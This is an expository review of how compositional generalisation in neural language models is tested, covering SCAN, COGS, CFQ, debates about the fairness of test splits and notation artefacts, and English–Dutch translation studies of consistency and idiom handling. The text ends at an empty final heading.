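# Testing compositional generalisation on natural-language corpora instead of synthetic grammars

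## What compositional generalisation is and how SCAN and COGS test it

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has just learned the word "quokka" can understand "the quokka under the table bit my brother" without having seen that sentence before, because she knows the words and how English combines them. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) want to know whether a model trained on examples can do the same. Since 2018 they have mostly tested this with small artificial languages, in which a grammar written by the researchers produces both the sentences and the correct outputs. The alternative is to test on text that people wrote or spoke for their own purposes, such as parliamentary proceedings. In such text, words have several senses and rules have exceptions.

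### Compositionality and systematicity

The idea comes from semantics, the study of meaning, where it is called the principle of compositionality. Potts (2025), in *Compositionality*, uses the linguist Barbara Partee's wording: the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and of how syntax combines them. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same parts but differ in meaning because syntax combines those parts differently.

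Taken literally, the principle requires very little. "Function" has its mathematical sense here, so the same parts in the same arrangement must always yield the same meaning, but the function need not be regular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) illustrates this with an invented language, Crypto-English, which is identical to English except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March" swap meanings. If English satisfies the principle, so does Crypto-English, yet nobody could work out the meanings of the two swapped sentences from their words and grammar.

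In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were poor models of the mind and set out a stricter demand, which they called systematicity. It means that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. They contrasted this with learning from a phrase book, where a traveller can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position, and anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They added that systematicity requires a word to make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to every expression in which it occurs. Idioms fail this condition, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help with "the man kicked the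 bucket", and they thought it uncertain how compositional natural languages are.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines compositional generalisation as the ability to systematically recombine learned elements to map new inputs made of those elements to their correct outputs. This requires an output distinct from the input, so most tests use translation or semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formula for its meaning). The definition concerns behaviour, which NLP researchers can measure. But Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about internal representations, and that a model may score well on a test through shortcuts that involve no structured representation.

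### The common design, and SCAN

For decades, researchers tested NLP models on a random split, dividing the data by chance into a training set and a test set. The two sets closely resemble each other, so a high score may reflect little more than that resemblance. In a compositional test, researchers instead choose certain combinations and keep every sentence containing them out of the training set, while making sure that each component still appears there in another context. They then test the model on the held-out combinations. The model's score on a random split serves as the baseline. A model that does well there has evidently learned the task, so a much lower score on the held-out combinations needs an explanation other than failure to learn the task.

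Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of compositional generalisation, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN pairs navigation commands in simplified English with the action sequences that carry them out. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" corresponds to LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" puts two left turns before the jump, "thrice" makes the walk happen three times, and "and" joins the two results in order. SCAN uses thirteen words and six actions, and its grammar generates 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer.

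Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks in 180 configurations. The networks read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. On a random split with 80% of the commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. With only 4% of the commands in training, accuracy was still about 93%.

In the harder SCAN test, networks had to interpret longer commands containing "jump" after seeing that verb only on its own in training. "Jump" was repeated so often that it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The training data also included every command built from the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". A person who knows what "jump", "run" and "run twice" mean knows what "jump twice" means, but the best network got 1.2% of the test commands right.

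When Lake and Baroni gave "turn left" the same treatment, however, the best network reached 90.3%. They explain that the action LTURN appears in the training answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks can learn how it combines, whereas JUMP appears only in the answer to the bare word "jump". Two splits built the same way thus gave scores almost ninety points apart, so no single score should be read as a model's compositional ability. Adding longer "jump" commands to training also improved the networks' accuracy on the remaining ones, which was 38.3% with eight added commands and 88.4% with thirty-two. The networks therefore generalised gradually, whereas a learner that had extracted the rule would not have needed the added examples.

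The philosopher Robert Hadley's distinction between weak and strong systematicity, which Vegner and colleagues apply to SCAN, helps to explain the gap between the random split and the held-out verb. A weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences as long as each word is in a position it occupied in training, while a strongly systematic learner can also handle words in new positions. The random split probably requires only weak systematicity, because so many commands recur inside longer ones. The "jump" split is meant to test strong systematicity, though Vegner and colleagues cite work by Bastings and others in which simple modelling tricks were enough to score well on SCAN.

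### COGS: a known word in a new role, a known structure in a new place

SCAN covers very little of English grammar, with no passives, subordinate clauses or verbs that take two objects. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is closer to ordinary language. Its grammar generates sentence types that Kim and Linzen estimate, from five corpora, make up 70–80% of naturally occurring English sentences. The model has to turn each sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the logical form represents a hedgehog, a particular cake and an event of eating, with the hedgehog as the agent and the cake as the thing eaten. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of new combination.

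In one kind of COGS test, the word "hedgehog" occurs once in training, as the subject of a sentence, and then appears in the test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation, in which a familiar word appears in a familiar sentence structure for the first time.

Structural generalisation involves a new sentence structure, rather than a new use of a particular word. In the COGS training set, nouns modified by a prepositional phrase always appear in the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test set puts them in the subject, as in "The cake on the table burned". The model has to treat "the cake on the table" as a noun phrase that can go wherever "the cake" can.

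Kim and Linzen trained three models from scratch: a Transformer (the architecture behind today's large language models) and two LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network). On ordinary test sentences drawn from the same grammar as the training data, accuracy was 96–99%. On the generalisation set, it averaged 35% for the Transformer, 32% for the one-directional LSTM and 16% for the two-directional one, and it varied a good deal between runs that differed only in their random starting point. The results for the two cases are below, along with those from a repeat of the experiment that used 100 training examples for each held-out word instead of one.

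| Case | Transformer | LSTM, one-directional | LSTM, two-directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedgehog" as object, 1 training example | 31% | 18% | 5% |
| "Hedgehog" as object, 100 training examples | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| Prepositional phrase in subject | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More training examples of the word largely solved the lexical problem but could not help with the structural one, because they included no modified subjects.

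Researchers have disputed whether the structural case is a fair test. Kim and Linzen conceded that it may be harder than what children face. In a corpus of speech to children, they found prepositional phrases on subjects only 13 times, against more than 100 on objects, but this means children do hear some examples. A stronger objection, from Geiger and others, is that a fair training set must show each rule applied to every form of argument it will later be tested on, and COGS never shows a sentence rule applied to a modified subject. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, find this too strict. They note that its proponents sometimes present the condition as sufficient for fairness and sometimes as necessary, and they argue that the evidence so far shows only that these particular structural cases are harder than these particular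 lexical ones. That seems right, because a handful of cases from one dataset cannot establish that a type of network is unable to generalise to new structures at all.

The scores are out of date, since they come from small networks of 2018 and 2020 that were trained only on the test's own data. Pretrained language models, whose training text includes many modified subjects, handle the prepositional-phrase case without difficulty, according to work that Moisio and colleagues review.

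### Atoms, compounds and divergence

In both data sets the researchers picked the held-out combinations by hand. Keysers and others proposed a more general way to describe a split when they introduced CFQ, a rule-generated set of database questions. They count atoms and compounds. Atoms are parts the test treats as indivisible, such as the dictionary form of a word or a grammatical relation, and compounds are combinations of atoms. In "Noah ate the cake", "eat", "cake" and the object relation can be atoms, and "cake" as the object of "eat" is then a compound.

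Atom divergence measures how much atom frequencies differ between the training and test data, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). Compound divergence is the same measure for compounds. A demanding compositional split has atom divergence near zero and compound divergence as high as possible, so that the same atoms appear about equally often in the training and test data but in different combinations.

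This is a looser requirement than the one in COGS, where the test combinations never occur in training. Kim and Linzen also object that a split chosen for its divergence need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A high-divergence split mixes thousands of small gaps, whereas "jump" and "hedgehog" each isolate one that can be named. However, the method needs only data in which someone can count atoms and compounds, so it could be applied to real text.

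### Scoring the output

SCAN and COGS both use exact-match accuracy, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer, symbol for symbol. This works because the grammar supplies one right answer per input, so scoring requires no judgement. However, near misses count as failures. In COGS, the Transformer's formula for "Paula packed" was marked wrong because it lacked its closing bracket. When the LSTMs were tested on passive uses of verbs they had been trained on only in the active, nearly all of their wrong answers had the right structure but some wrong detail, such as "inflate" in place of "bless".

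Exact match tests a model's command of the notation as well as its ability to compose. Wu and others showed how much the notation can matter with ReCOGS, a version of COGS that rewrites the formulas without changing their meaning. Vegner and colleagues report that the same kinds of model did much better on structural generalisation after the rewrite.

A sentence can have several correct translations. A good translator might begin a sentence with "however" or put "but" in the middle, and exact match would reject one of the two. Researchers therefore score translations by their overlap with a reference translation. BLEU counts how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. chrF compares sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending gets partial credit, which suits languages with many inflections.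 Both scores usually run from 0 to 100.

Because of this tolerance, one mistranslated word in a long sentence barely changes the score, even if the test was meant to check that word. Lake and Baroni used both kinds of scoring in a small English–French experiment. Their network reached a BLEU score of 28.6 on ordinary short sentences. They then trained a fresh network with the sentence "I am daxy" added many times to the training data, and BLEU on the ordinary sentences fell by less than a point. For the invented adjective, they checked whether each translation was right. The network translated "he is daxy" correctly but failed on the other seven constructions, including "you are daxy" and "I am not daxy".

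### Where test data come from

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in NLP and sorted their experiments partly by the source of the difference between training and test data. These sources differ in how much researchers control. With fully generated data, as in SCAN and COGS, researchers decide both which sentences exist and which go into training. When the difference arises naturally, as between newspapers from different years, researchers decide neither, so they cannot choose a combination to hold out.

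The two options in between are the ones that bring compositional tests to real language. Researchers can take a natural corpus and have an algorithm split it in a way that would not occur naturally. Raunak and others did this with translation corpora when they reserved the longer sentences for the test. The sentences remain authentic, but the test can include only combinations that someone happened to write. Researchers can also train a model on natural text and generate only the test sentences, as Dankers and others did for machine translation. This lets them control exactly what each test sentence probes, but not which combinations, idioms and gaps the training text contains.

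## The case for tests generated from rules

A model that mistranslates a newspaper sentence may have failed to combine the words, or it may not have learned that one of them has a second sense or that the phrase is an idiom. Moisio and colleagues point out that these failures are hard to tell apart in a neural network because nobody can directly read what it has learned. Generated data largely avoid this problem. Researchers who write the grammar know every word and rule behind each sentence. They can leave out idioms and double meanings, decide how often each construction occurs, and trace a failure to the one combination they withheld. Lake and Baroni could measure how much each batch of added "jump" commands helped because they had the complete list of commands.

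High scores on natural text can also be misleading. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) notes that successful models often rely on local tricks, which fail on examples very similar to those in training. Artificial data also lets the experimenter state exactly how complex each example is, without reference to the model under test.

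### How CFQ generates a question

The most developed version of this case uses CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset that Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. CFQ pairs English questions, mostly about films, companies and family relations, with queries to Freebase, a public database of facts. The questions range from simple ones like "What did Commerzbank acquire?" to harder ones like "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The model has to write the query in SPARQL, a database language. Placeholders replace names, so "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`.

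Four kinds of rules produce each pair. Grammar rules generate the English wording and an intermediate logical form. Inference rules transform logical forms independently of both English and SPARQL, and resolution rules turn the pieces of the logical form into SPARQL. Knowledge rules supply expressions that apply universally, which lets the other rules stay general.

The program that generates CFQ's questions records every rule it applies and how the applications depend on one another, so nobody has to annotate the questions afterwards. The atoms in CFQ are the rules, and the compounds are parts of this record that combine several rules. Keysers and colleagues also considered ComplexWebQuestions, a set of 34,689 questions that people had reworded by hand, but found it unsuitable because its structure would be hard to annotate consistently.

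CFQ was designed to have "few and meaningful atoms", and it has 443 rules (SCAN has 38). When the set of rules is small, the variety of the questions has to come from combining them. This leaves many compounds to hold out, while each rule recurs often enough to be about equally common in training and test. Every rule also had to behave the same way wherever it applies, with no "if-then-else" conditions, so a model cannot fail because it missed an exception.

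Each name in CFQ refers to exactly one entity, and the rules avoid sentences with two possible structures and plurals with two possible readings. To keep the questions plausible, the program runs each query against Freebase and drops the question if the query has no match. It also filters out oddities such as a question about a "female person whose gender is female". This leaves 239,357 distinct questions. Their queries follow 34,921 different patterns once names and properties are masked, compared with 488 for the 80,654 questions in WikiSQL, an earlier data set.

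### Scores on random and maximum-divergence splits

For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and be tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combine the same atoms into different compounds. For the experiments, an algorithm chose about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions so that compound divergence was about 0.7 and atom divergence only 0.02. Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch, including a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They also regenerated SCAN with a record of its rules and split it in the same way. The table gives mean accuracy.

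| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Accuracy on the random split of CFQ stayed above 95% with a tenth of the training data, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the gap. Keysers and colleagues then made splits with intermediate levels of compound divergence, and accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits (measured by R²), while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%.

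The errors were also easy to diagnose. The most common was leaving out part of the query. For example, when asked who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best system ignored "executive produced".

Even so, compound divergence does not determine how hard a split is. The three maximum-divergence splits of CFQ had almost identical divergences, between 0.69 and 0.71, but the networks scored 29–37% on the first, which implies an average of roughly 10% on the other two. The splits also did not fully control for length, since the training queries were on average only 73–84% as long as the test queries. Moisio and colleagues found the opposite correlation in variants of SCAN, where accuracy rose with compound divergence. The divergence there came from adding new constructions to the training data while the test set stayed the same. A high compound divergence can therefore mean that the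 test set is further from the training data, or that the training data offer broader support for it.

### Artefacts in SCAN

Although SCAN is simple, other researchers soon found that it had properties nobody had meant to test. In 2018 Bastings and others pointed out that there are few dependencies between the actions in a SCAN output. In an English sentence, by contrast, a singular subject calls for a singular verb, so a translator has to keep track of what she has already written. Simple tricks are therefore enough to score well on SCAN, and Moisio and colleagues report that Bastings and others did not consider such scores a realistic indicator of how well a model generalises.

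The low scores on the "jump" split were also misleading. The original SCAN has only three other verbs that behave like "jump" ("walk", "run" and "look"), so a network has very little evidence that such a class of words exists. Patel and others (2022) added more verbs and found that Transformers came close to perfect accuracy on "jump", even though it was still absent from longer training commands. In a similar experiment, Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy was 3% with ten invented verbs added and 93% with ninety, with about the same amount of training data. SCAN's small vocabulary was thus a major reason for the 1.2% accuracy that Lake and Baroni reported.

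Changing how commands are presented to the network can also raise scores. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, raised accuracy on the "jump" split to 47.8% without changing the network's architecture. Their program finds recurring templates in the training commands, puts placeholders in the open slots, and restores the words at the end. This challenges the original result less than the added verbs do, because the program does part of the composing before the network sees the command. Katrapati and Shrivastava also review specialised architectures that have reached perfect or near-perfect scores on tests such as SCAN, COGS and CFQ. The low scores in the table above therefore describe standard networks of 2019, not neural methods in general.

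### How the notation of COGS affects scores

COGS numbers each variable in a logical form by the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero. In "A cat rolled Lina", the cat is `x _ 1`. Only the number distinguishes one variable from another, so the letter and underscore carry no information. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, deleted them and changed nothing else. The Transformer's accuracy rose from 74% to 92% when a name moved from subject to object, and from 62% to 81% when a name that had appeared only by itself in training had to be an object. In the training formulas, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so 4,279 times. Wu, Manning and Potts suggest the original format lowered accuracy because this imbalance biases a network towards writing "x" where a name belongs.

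Two of the three structural cases in COGS test deeper nesting than any in training, and the variable numbers in the formulas make these cases harder. COGS trains models on sentences such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted" and tests them on sentences with three to twelve levels of nesting. More nesting makes a sentence longer, so the correct formula contains variable numbers that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which introduced the high numbers without any deeper nesting. The networks then beat the best published results on deep nesting by a wide margin. Much of their apparent inability to handle recursion was an inability to handle unfamiliar numerals and longer sequences.

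Scores on the remaining structural case, the prepositional phrase in the subject, were harder to raise. COGS trains models on such phrases only in objects, which usually come late in the sentence, so the phrases always appear with fairly high position numbers. Wu and colleagues loosened this link by moving some objects to the front of the sentence and inserting the filler word "um". The Transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5% and the LSTM's from 0% to 8.7%. In a separate experiment, they added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" in both subjects and objects, and the Transformer reached 24.7% and the LSTM 54.9%. When the formulas for these phrases used the same symbol as those for prepositional phrases, the scores were 82.7% and 88.7% respectively.

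Moisio and colleagues dispute what the added phrases show. If "painting" has the same notation as "on" or "beside", it is effectively another preposition, and the network has now seen the supposedly new structure in a subject. They also tested whether numbering explains the gain. If the added phrases help because they introduce low numbers and early positions, phrases in subjects alone should help just as much, but accuracy was 32.0% with the phrases in both positions and 0.2% with the phrases only in subjects. Numbering therefore cannot explain this gain, though the experiment with "um" suggests that it explains part of the failure.

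ReCOGS, the revised test, uses arbitrary variable numbers and accepts any consistent renaming of them. On the subject-phrase case, where both networks had scored zero on COGS, the LSTM averages 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. Yet ReCOGS is harder overall, because the link between variable numbers and word positions in COGS had helped the networks on other cases. Incidental features of the COGS notation had therefore lowered some scores and raised others.

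Some changes of notation also change the task. Models scored much better after Qiu and others removed the variables from COGS, but some of the improvement came from deleting a hard part of the meaning. Wu and colleagues show that the new formula for "A zebra needs to walk" doesn't specify that the zebra with the need is also the one that should walk.

### The dispute over fairness

Even without artefacts of notation, the training data may not contain enough information to determine the right answer. Geiger and colleagues proposed a formal check for this, using a deliberately simple learner that only fills in a table. For every training example, the learner receives the tree of operations that leads to the answer, with the correct value at each step, and stores what each operation returned for each input. A training set is fair if this learner then answers every test example correctly.

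Their illustration is a set of eight logical sentences, built from the values true and false, the conditional "if … then", negation, and an operator that leaves a value unchanged. Four of these sentences are enough for training if they show the conditional with all four pairs of truth values and each of the other operators with both values. The learner can then evaluate the other four sentences, because its table stores truth values rather than whole sentences.

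They then built a hard task that passes the check. A model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and the grammar defines more than 10²⁶ pairs of sentences. After 500,000 training examples, the table-filling learner made no mistakes. Four standard networks, which also received the intermediate answers, scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%. Two networks whose structure aligned the two sentences piece by piece reached 80% and 90%. Missing data cannot explain the failures in this experiment. That guarantee is probably the best single argument for generated tests, because it is possible only if the researchers know every input that every operation received in training.

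The subject-phrase case in COGS fails the check because the table has no entry for a subject with a prepositional phrase. Jabbar and others (2025) consider such an entry necessary and call the case ill-posed. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and others support this by showing that the case becomes easy when some test sentences are added to the training data, and that a lexical case becomes hard when the test word's distribution no longer resembles that of other words in its class. Moisio and colleagues object that this shows only a difference in difficulty. They also argue that people are the right standard, and that people readily understand a long, elaborate subject whose exact structure is new to them.

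The comparison with people is weakened by a difference in experience: an adult reader of English has seen modified subjects many times, even if none had exactly this form, while a model trained on COGS has seen none. Wu and colleagues add that natural languages often treat subjects and objects differently, and that learners presumably infer such restrictions partly from what they never hear. A model could reasonably infer from COGS that prepositional phrases belong only in objects.

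But the table-filling standard excludes too much if we take it literally. The table would have no entry for "hedgehog" as an object either, since that meaning never filled that role in training. The hedgehog case counts as fair only if the learner can ignore which noun it is dealing with. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) measures, without training any model, how much of each COGS case the training data cover if a learner ignores certain distinctions. If argument positions count as equivalent, the data cover at least 99.8% of the sentences in which a word moves from one position to another. For words that appeared in training only by themselves, the data cover nothing unless words of the same class count as interchangeable. The remaining gaps come mainly from sentence structures without support in training.

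A case can thus be fair to one learner and unfair to another. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) describes a parser that scores 100% on all eighteen lexical cases of COGS and passes two of the three structural ones, but gets 0% on prepositional phrases in subjects. The parser's grammar treats combining a verb with a modified noun phrase on its left as a different operation from combining it with one on its right, and the training data contain only the second. A learner with a single category of noun phrase would not need an operation missing from its training data. A score of 0% on this case is therefore evidence about the categories a model has formed, but poor evidence that the model cannot compose.

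### Can a data set isolate compositionality?

Moisio and colleagues conclude from these episodes that no test can isolate compositionality. They argue that it is an abstract property, so any test has to embody it in a data set, which will also have a vocabulary of some size, sentences of some length and a notation for its outputs. Researchers should therefore find out which other properties affect the scores and control for them.

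SCAN is equally compositional with a handful of verbs or a hundred, yet accuracy on "jump" differs by about ninety percentage points between the two versions. No number of verbs is the neutral choice, so no single score measures composition alone. Keysers and colleagues claimed too much when they wrote that compound divergence "seems to capture the core difficulty" for their networks.

But researchers can still make comparisons in which only one property changes. Examples include deleting two symbols from every COGS formula and removing the participial phrases from the objects. Both were possible because the researchers could regenerate the data. Some properties, however, cannot be changed independently. Deeper nesting always lengthens a sentence, and in a data set of fixed size, more constructions mean fewer examples of each.

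Natural corpora also have vocabularies, lengths and notations, and researchers have far less power to vary these one at a time, so the argument is not a reason to prefer natural corpora either. It does show a limit to what generated data can establish. Researchers can learn by varying SCAN that the number of verbs matters a great deal, but they have to look at real text to find out how many similar verbs a model trained on English has to learn from.

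## The case for testing on real language

Researchers who generate their own data deliberately leave out idioms and ambiguous words. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021), in *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, object that this removes much of what makes natural language hard to compose. They argue that artificial tests therefore cannot show how a model handles real sentences, and they support this with a large study of machine translation.

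### Local and global compositionality

In arithmetic, (3 + 5) equals 8 wherever it occurs, so anyone evaluating a longer expression can work out each bracket separately and then combine the results. SCAN commands work the same way, and Dankers and colleagues compare "walk twice after jump thrice" to (2 + 1) × (4 − 5). This is local compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its own parts. A translator working locally would translate "the girl" the same way whatever verb followed it. If two clauses were joined by "and" and someone changed the first, she would keep her translation of the second.

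Understanding a phrase in a real sentence often requires information from outside the phrase, and composition that uses such information is called global. "Dates" are fruit in "these dates are perfect for our dish" and days in "these dates are perfect for our wedding". "Kicked the bucket" usually means "died", but it is literal in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". "Every human likes a cat" has a scope ambiguity, because it can mean that each person likes some cat or that everybody likes the same cat. Both readings have the same words in the same order, so a listener has to use context to choose between them.

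Even phrases with the same meaning are not always interchangeable. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) borrow an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Suppose the meaning of a sentence is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Any two tautologies X and Y then have the same meaning, because both are true in every situation. Under local composition, "Peter thinks that X" would have to mean the same as "Peter thinks that Y", but Peter may have noticed that X is true without ever considering Y.

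Partee's loose definition of compositionality allows for all these cases. If composition has to be local, natural language is hardly compositional at all. But if it can be global, compositionality is less clearly useful, because knowing the parts of a phrase doesn't help a learner much if they also need the rest of the sentence to combine them. Dankers and colleagues conclude that a model needs local composition to generalise reliably and global composition for the phrases that require it.

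SCAN and COGS require only local composition. A program that applied strict rules could score 100% on SCAN and still translate "raining cats and dogs" word for word, so a high score is not evidence that a model can handle real language. A low score is harder to dismiss, because if real language also needs local composition, a model that cannot compose locally at all would have trouble with ordinary English too.

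A related doubt is whether a good model of language has to follow systematic rules throughout. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, notes that a language could allow endless new expressions without forming them by systematic rules, and that modern languages have many patterns that are only partly productive.

### Measuring consistency in English–Dutch translation

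Dankers and colleagues trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch, two languages the researchers know well. Their largest training set had 69 million sentence pairs from OPUS, a public archive of translated text. They also used a medium set with an eighth of those pairs (8.6 million) and a small set of about one million. On each set they trained five models of about 80 million parameters, which differed only in their random starting point. BLEU scores on professionally translated sentences averaged 20.6 for the small set, 24.4 for the medium and 25.8 for the full one. The researchers had planned to measure BLEU on two standard test sets, but found almost all of both in their training corpus.

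The models were tested on three kinds of sentence. Synthetic sentences come from ten templates filled with a varied vocabulary, such as "The poet criticises the king." Semi-natural sentences put longer phrases from OPUS into templates, as in "The woman wants to use the Internet as a means of communication." Natural sentences come from OPUS unchanged.

The researchers measured consistency, reasoning that a systematic translator should interpret an expression the same way in different contexts. They translated a sentence, changed one part, translated it again, and checked whether the rest of the translation had stayed the same. They could not measure accuracy as in SCAN, because they had not withheld any combinations from training and there was no single correct translation.

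The first test of recombined phrases swapped one noun for another. The translations before and after the swap counted as consistent if they differed in one word, apart from the article, since some Dutch nouns take "de" and others "het". The second test joined two sentences with "and", changed either a noun in the first sentence or the whole first sentence, and compared the translations of the second. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs. For joined sentences, the second column describes the second sentence, because the first was always synthetic.

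| Change | Test sentences | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million pairs | 69 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the subject | synthetic | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| Noun in the subject | semi-natural | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| Noun in the verb phrase | synthetic | 76% | 87% | 88% |
| Noun in the first of two joined sentences | synthetic | 81% | 90% | 92% |
| Noun in the first of two joined sentences | semi-natural | 65% | 73% | 76% |
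| Noun in the first of two joined sentences | natural | 58% | 67% | 72% |
| Whole first sentence | synthetic | 53% | 76% | 82% |
| Whole first sentence | semi-natural | 29% | 49% | 49% |
| Whole first sentence | natural | 25% | 39% | 47% |

Even with the full corpus, replacing an unrelated first sentence changed the translation of a natural second sentence more than half the time, so the models were clearly not translating locally. Length probably explains part of the difference between synthetic and natural sentences, because a single changed word makes a pair inconsistent and longer sentences have more words that can change.

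Consistency mostly rose with the amount of training data. Dankers and colleagues find this "somewhat contradictory", since compositionality is supposed to explain how people generalise from only a few examples.

The test with synonyms gave similar results. OPUS contains both British and American English, which provided 20 pairs of words with the same Dutch translation, such as "doughnut" and "donut" or "aubergine" and "eggplant". With the full corpus, swapping one for the other left the whole translation unchanged in 76% of synthetic sentences and 63% of natural ones. The translation of the synonym itself stayed the same more often, in 93% and 85% of cases, so many of the changes were elsewhere in the sentence. The three pairs with the lowest consistency, including "flautist" and "flutist", were among the rarest in the corpus. Some errors were strange, such as the translation of "donut" as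 "ezel" (donkey) in a sentence about a king eating one.

### Idioms and overgeneralisation

For idioms, Dankers and colleagues looked for the opposite fault, translation that is too local. Translating an idiom literally is overgeneralisation, which means applying a general rule to an exception. The term comes from research on language learning, where the standard example is a child who says "goed" instead of "went". Her mistake suggests that she has learned the rule for the past tense.

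The researchers chose 20 English idioms that occur at least 200 times in OPUS and have non-literal Dutch translations more than 80% of the time. They detected literal translations by keyword. For example, a good Dutch translation of "by heart" is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"), so a translation containing "hart" ("heart") counted as literal. They repeated the check at ten points during training.

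The models went through three phases. At first they produced only common Dutch words, with no sign of the idiom. Then they translated the idioms literally, and after that they gradually learned the correct translations. At the peak of the second phase, models trained on the full corpus translated "by heart" literally in 90% of natural sentences, but "come to terms with" in only 11%. Across all 20 idioms, the peak averaged 68%. Peaks were about as high with less training data, but models trained on the smaller sets were still translating idioms literally more often when training ended.

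The models also translated idioms literally more often in synthetic and semi-natural sentences than in natural ones. When the researchers surrounded each idiom with ten random words, nearly all the translations were literal, even for "out of the blue", which the models rarely got wrong in a sentence. The models therefore needed a suitable context to translate an idiom correctly, and had not simply stored it as a unit with a fixed translation.

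More compositional models may not always be better. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) reports that Transformers translating from English into seven European languages typically render idioms word for word, and it recommends caution about making translation models more compositional. Training that makes a model more consistent on recombined phrases could also make it worse at idioms.

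### Which inconsistencies are errors?

A translation can change without becoming wrong, so Dankers and colleagues read 900 inconsistent pairs from the tests of recombined phrases and another 900 from the synonym test, and classified every change. For recombined phrases, 40% of the changes were errors in one of the two translations, 38% were rephrasings, 16% reflected an ambiguity in the English and 6% were formatting differences.

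In a typical rephrasing, "king" was changed to "father" in one half of the sentence, and the model moved the Dutch word for "definitely" to another acceptable position in the other half. Ambiguous words included "director", which the models translated sometimes as the head of a company and sometimes as a maker of films. The errors included "poets" translated as "potten" (pots) and "general" as "wandeling" (a walk). For each error, the model had translated the word correctly in the other sentence of the pair, so it had learned the word and would have done better to translate it locally.

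The share of changes that were errors fell as the training data grew, from 59% for models trained on the small set to 34% for the medium set and 27% for the full one. With the full corpus, replacing the first sentence altered the translation of a natural second sentence in 53% of cases. If about 27% of those changes were errors, the replacement led to a mistake in roughly one case in seven, far below the 53% failure rate one might infer from the consistency score. This is only an estimate, because the 27% is an average over different kinds of test sentence.

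Consistency can also hide errors, because a pair of translations counts as consistent if the model makes the same mistake in both. The score therefore measures how stable a model's translations are, and researchers need human judgement to find out whether they are correct.

Still, the harmless changes don't show that the models used context well. Dankers and colleagues checked whether switching from British to American spelling led to a suitable change of style elsewhere in the sentence, and found no sign that it did. A model that rewords a sentence for no reason is also less predictable, and even a small rewording can change the meaning. For example, the models translated "the single largest" business sometimes as "the largest" and sometimes as "the only largest".

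### Two unresolved difficulties

Dankers and colleagues raise two difficulties for any test of this kind. One is that compositionality is about meaning, while the test can only examine translations. They assume that a sentence has one meaning, but it has many correct translations. If a model switches from "atleet" to "sporter", two Dutch words for an athlete, because of an unrelated word elsewhere, its behaviour is not local, yet a reader might not mind. Penalising every such change sets a stricter standard than correct translation, but allowing them requires a way to separate harmless changes from harmful ones.

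The other difficulty is that nobody has settled how locally a good model should translate. Dankers and colleagues suggest that a model should translate locally when it can and use more context when it must, as people seem to do. They argue that the synthetic sentences can be translated locally and therefore should be. But even these sentences were less clear-cut than intended. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims …", the second half may or may not be part of the wish, and Dutch word order differs between the two readings. For natural text, somebody would have to decide sentence by sentence how much context a translator should use.

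### Idiom translation by large language models

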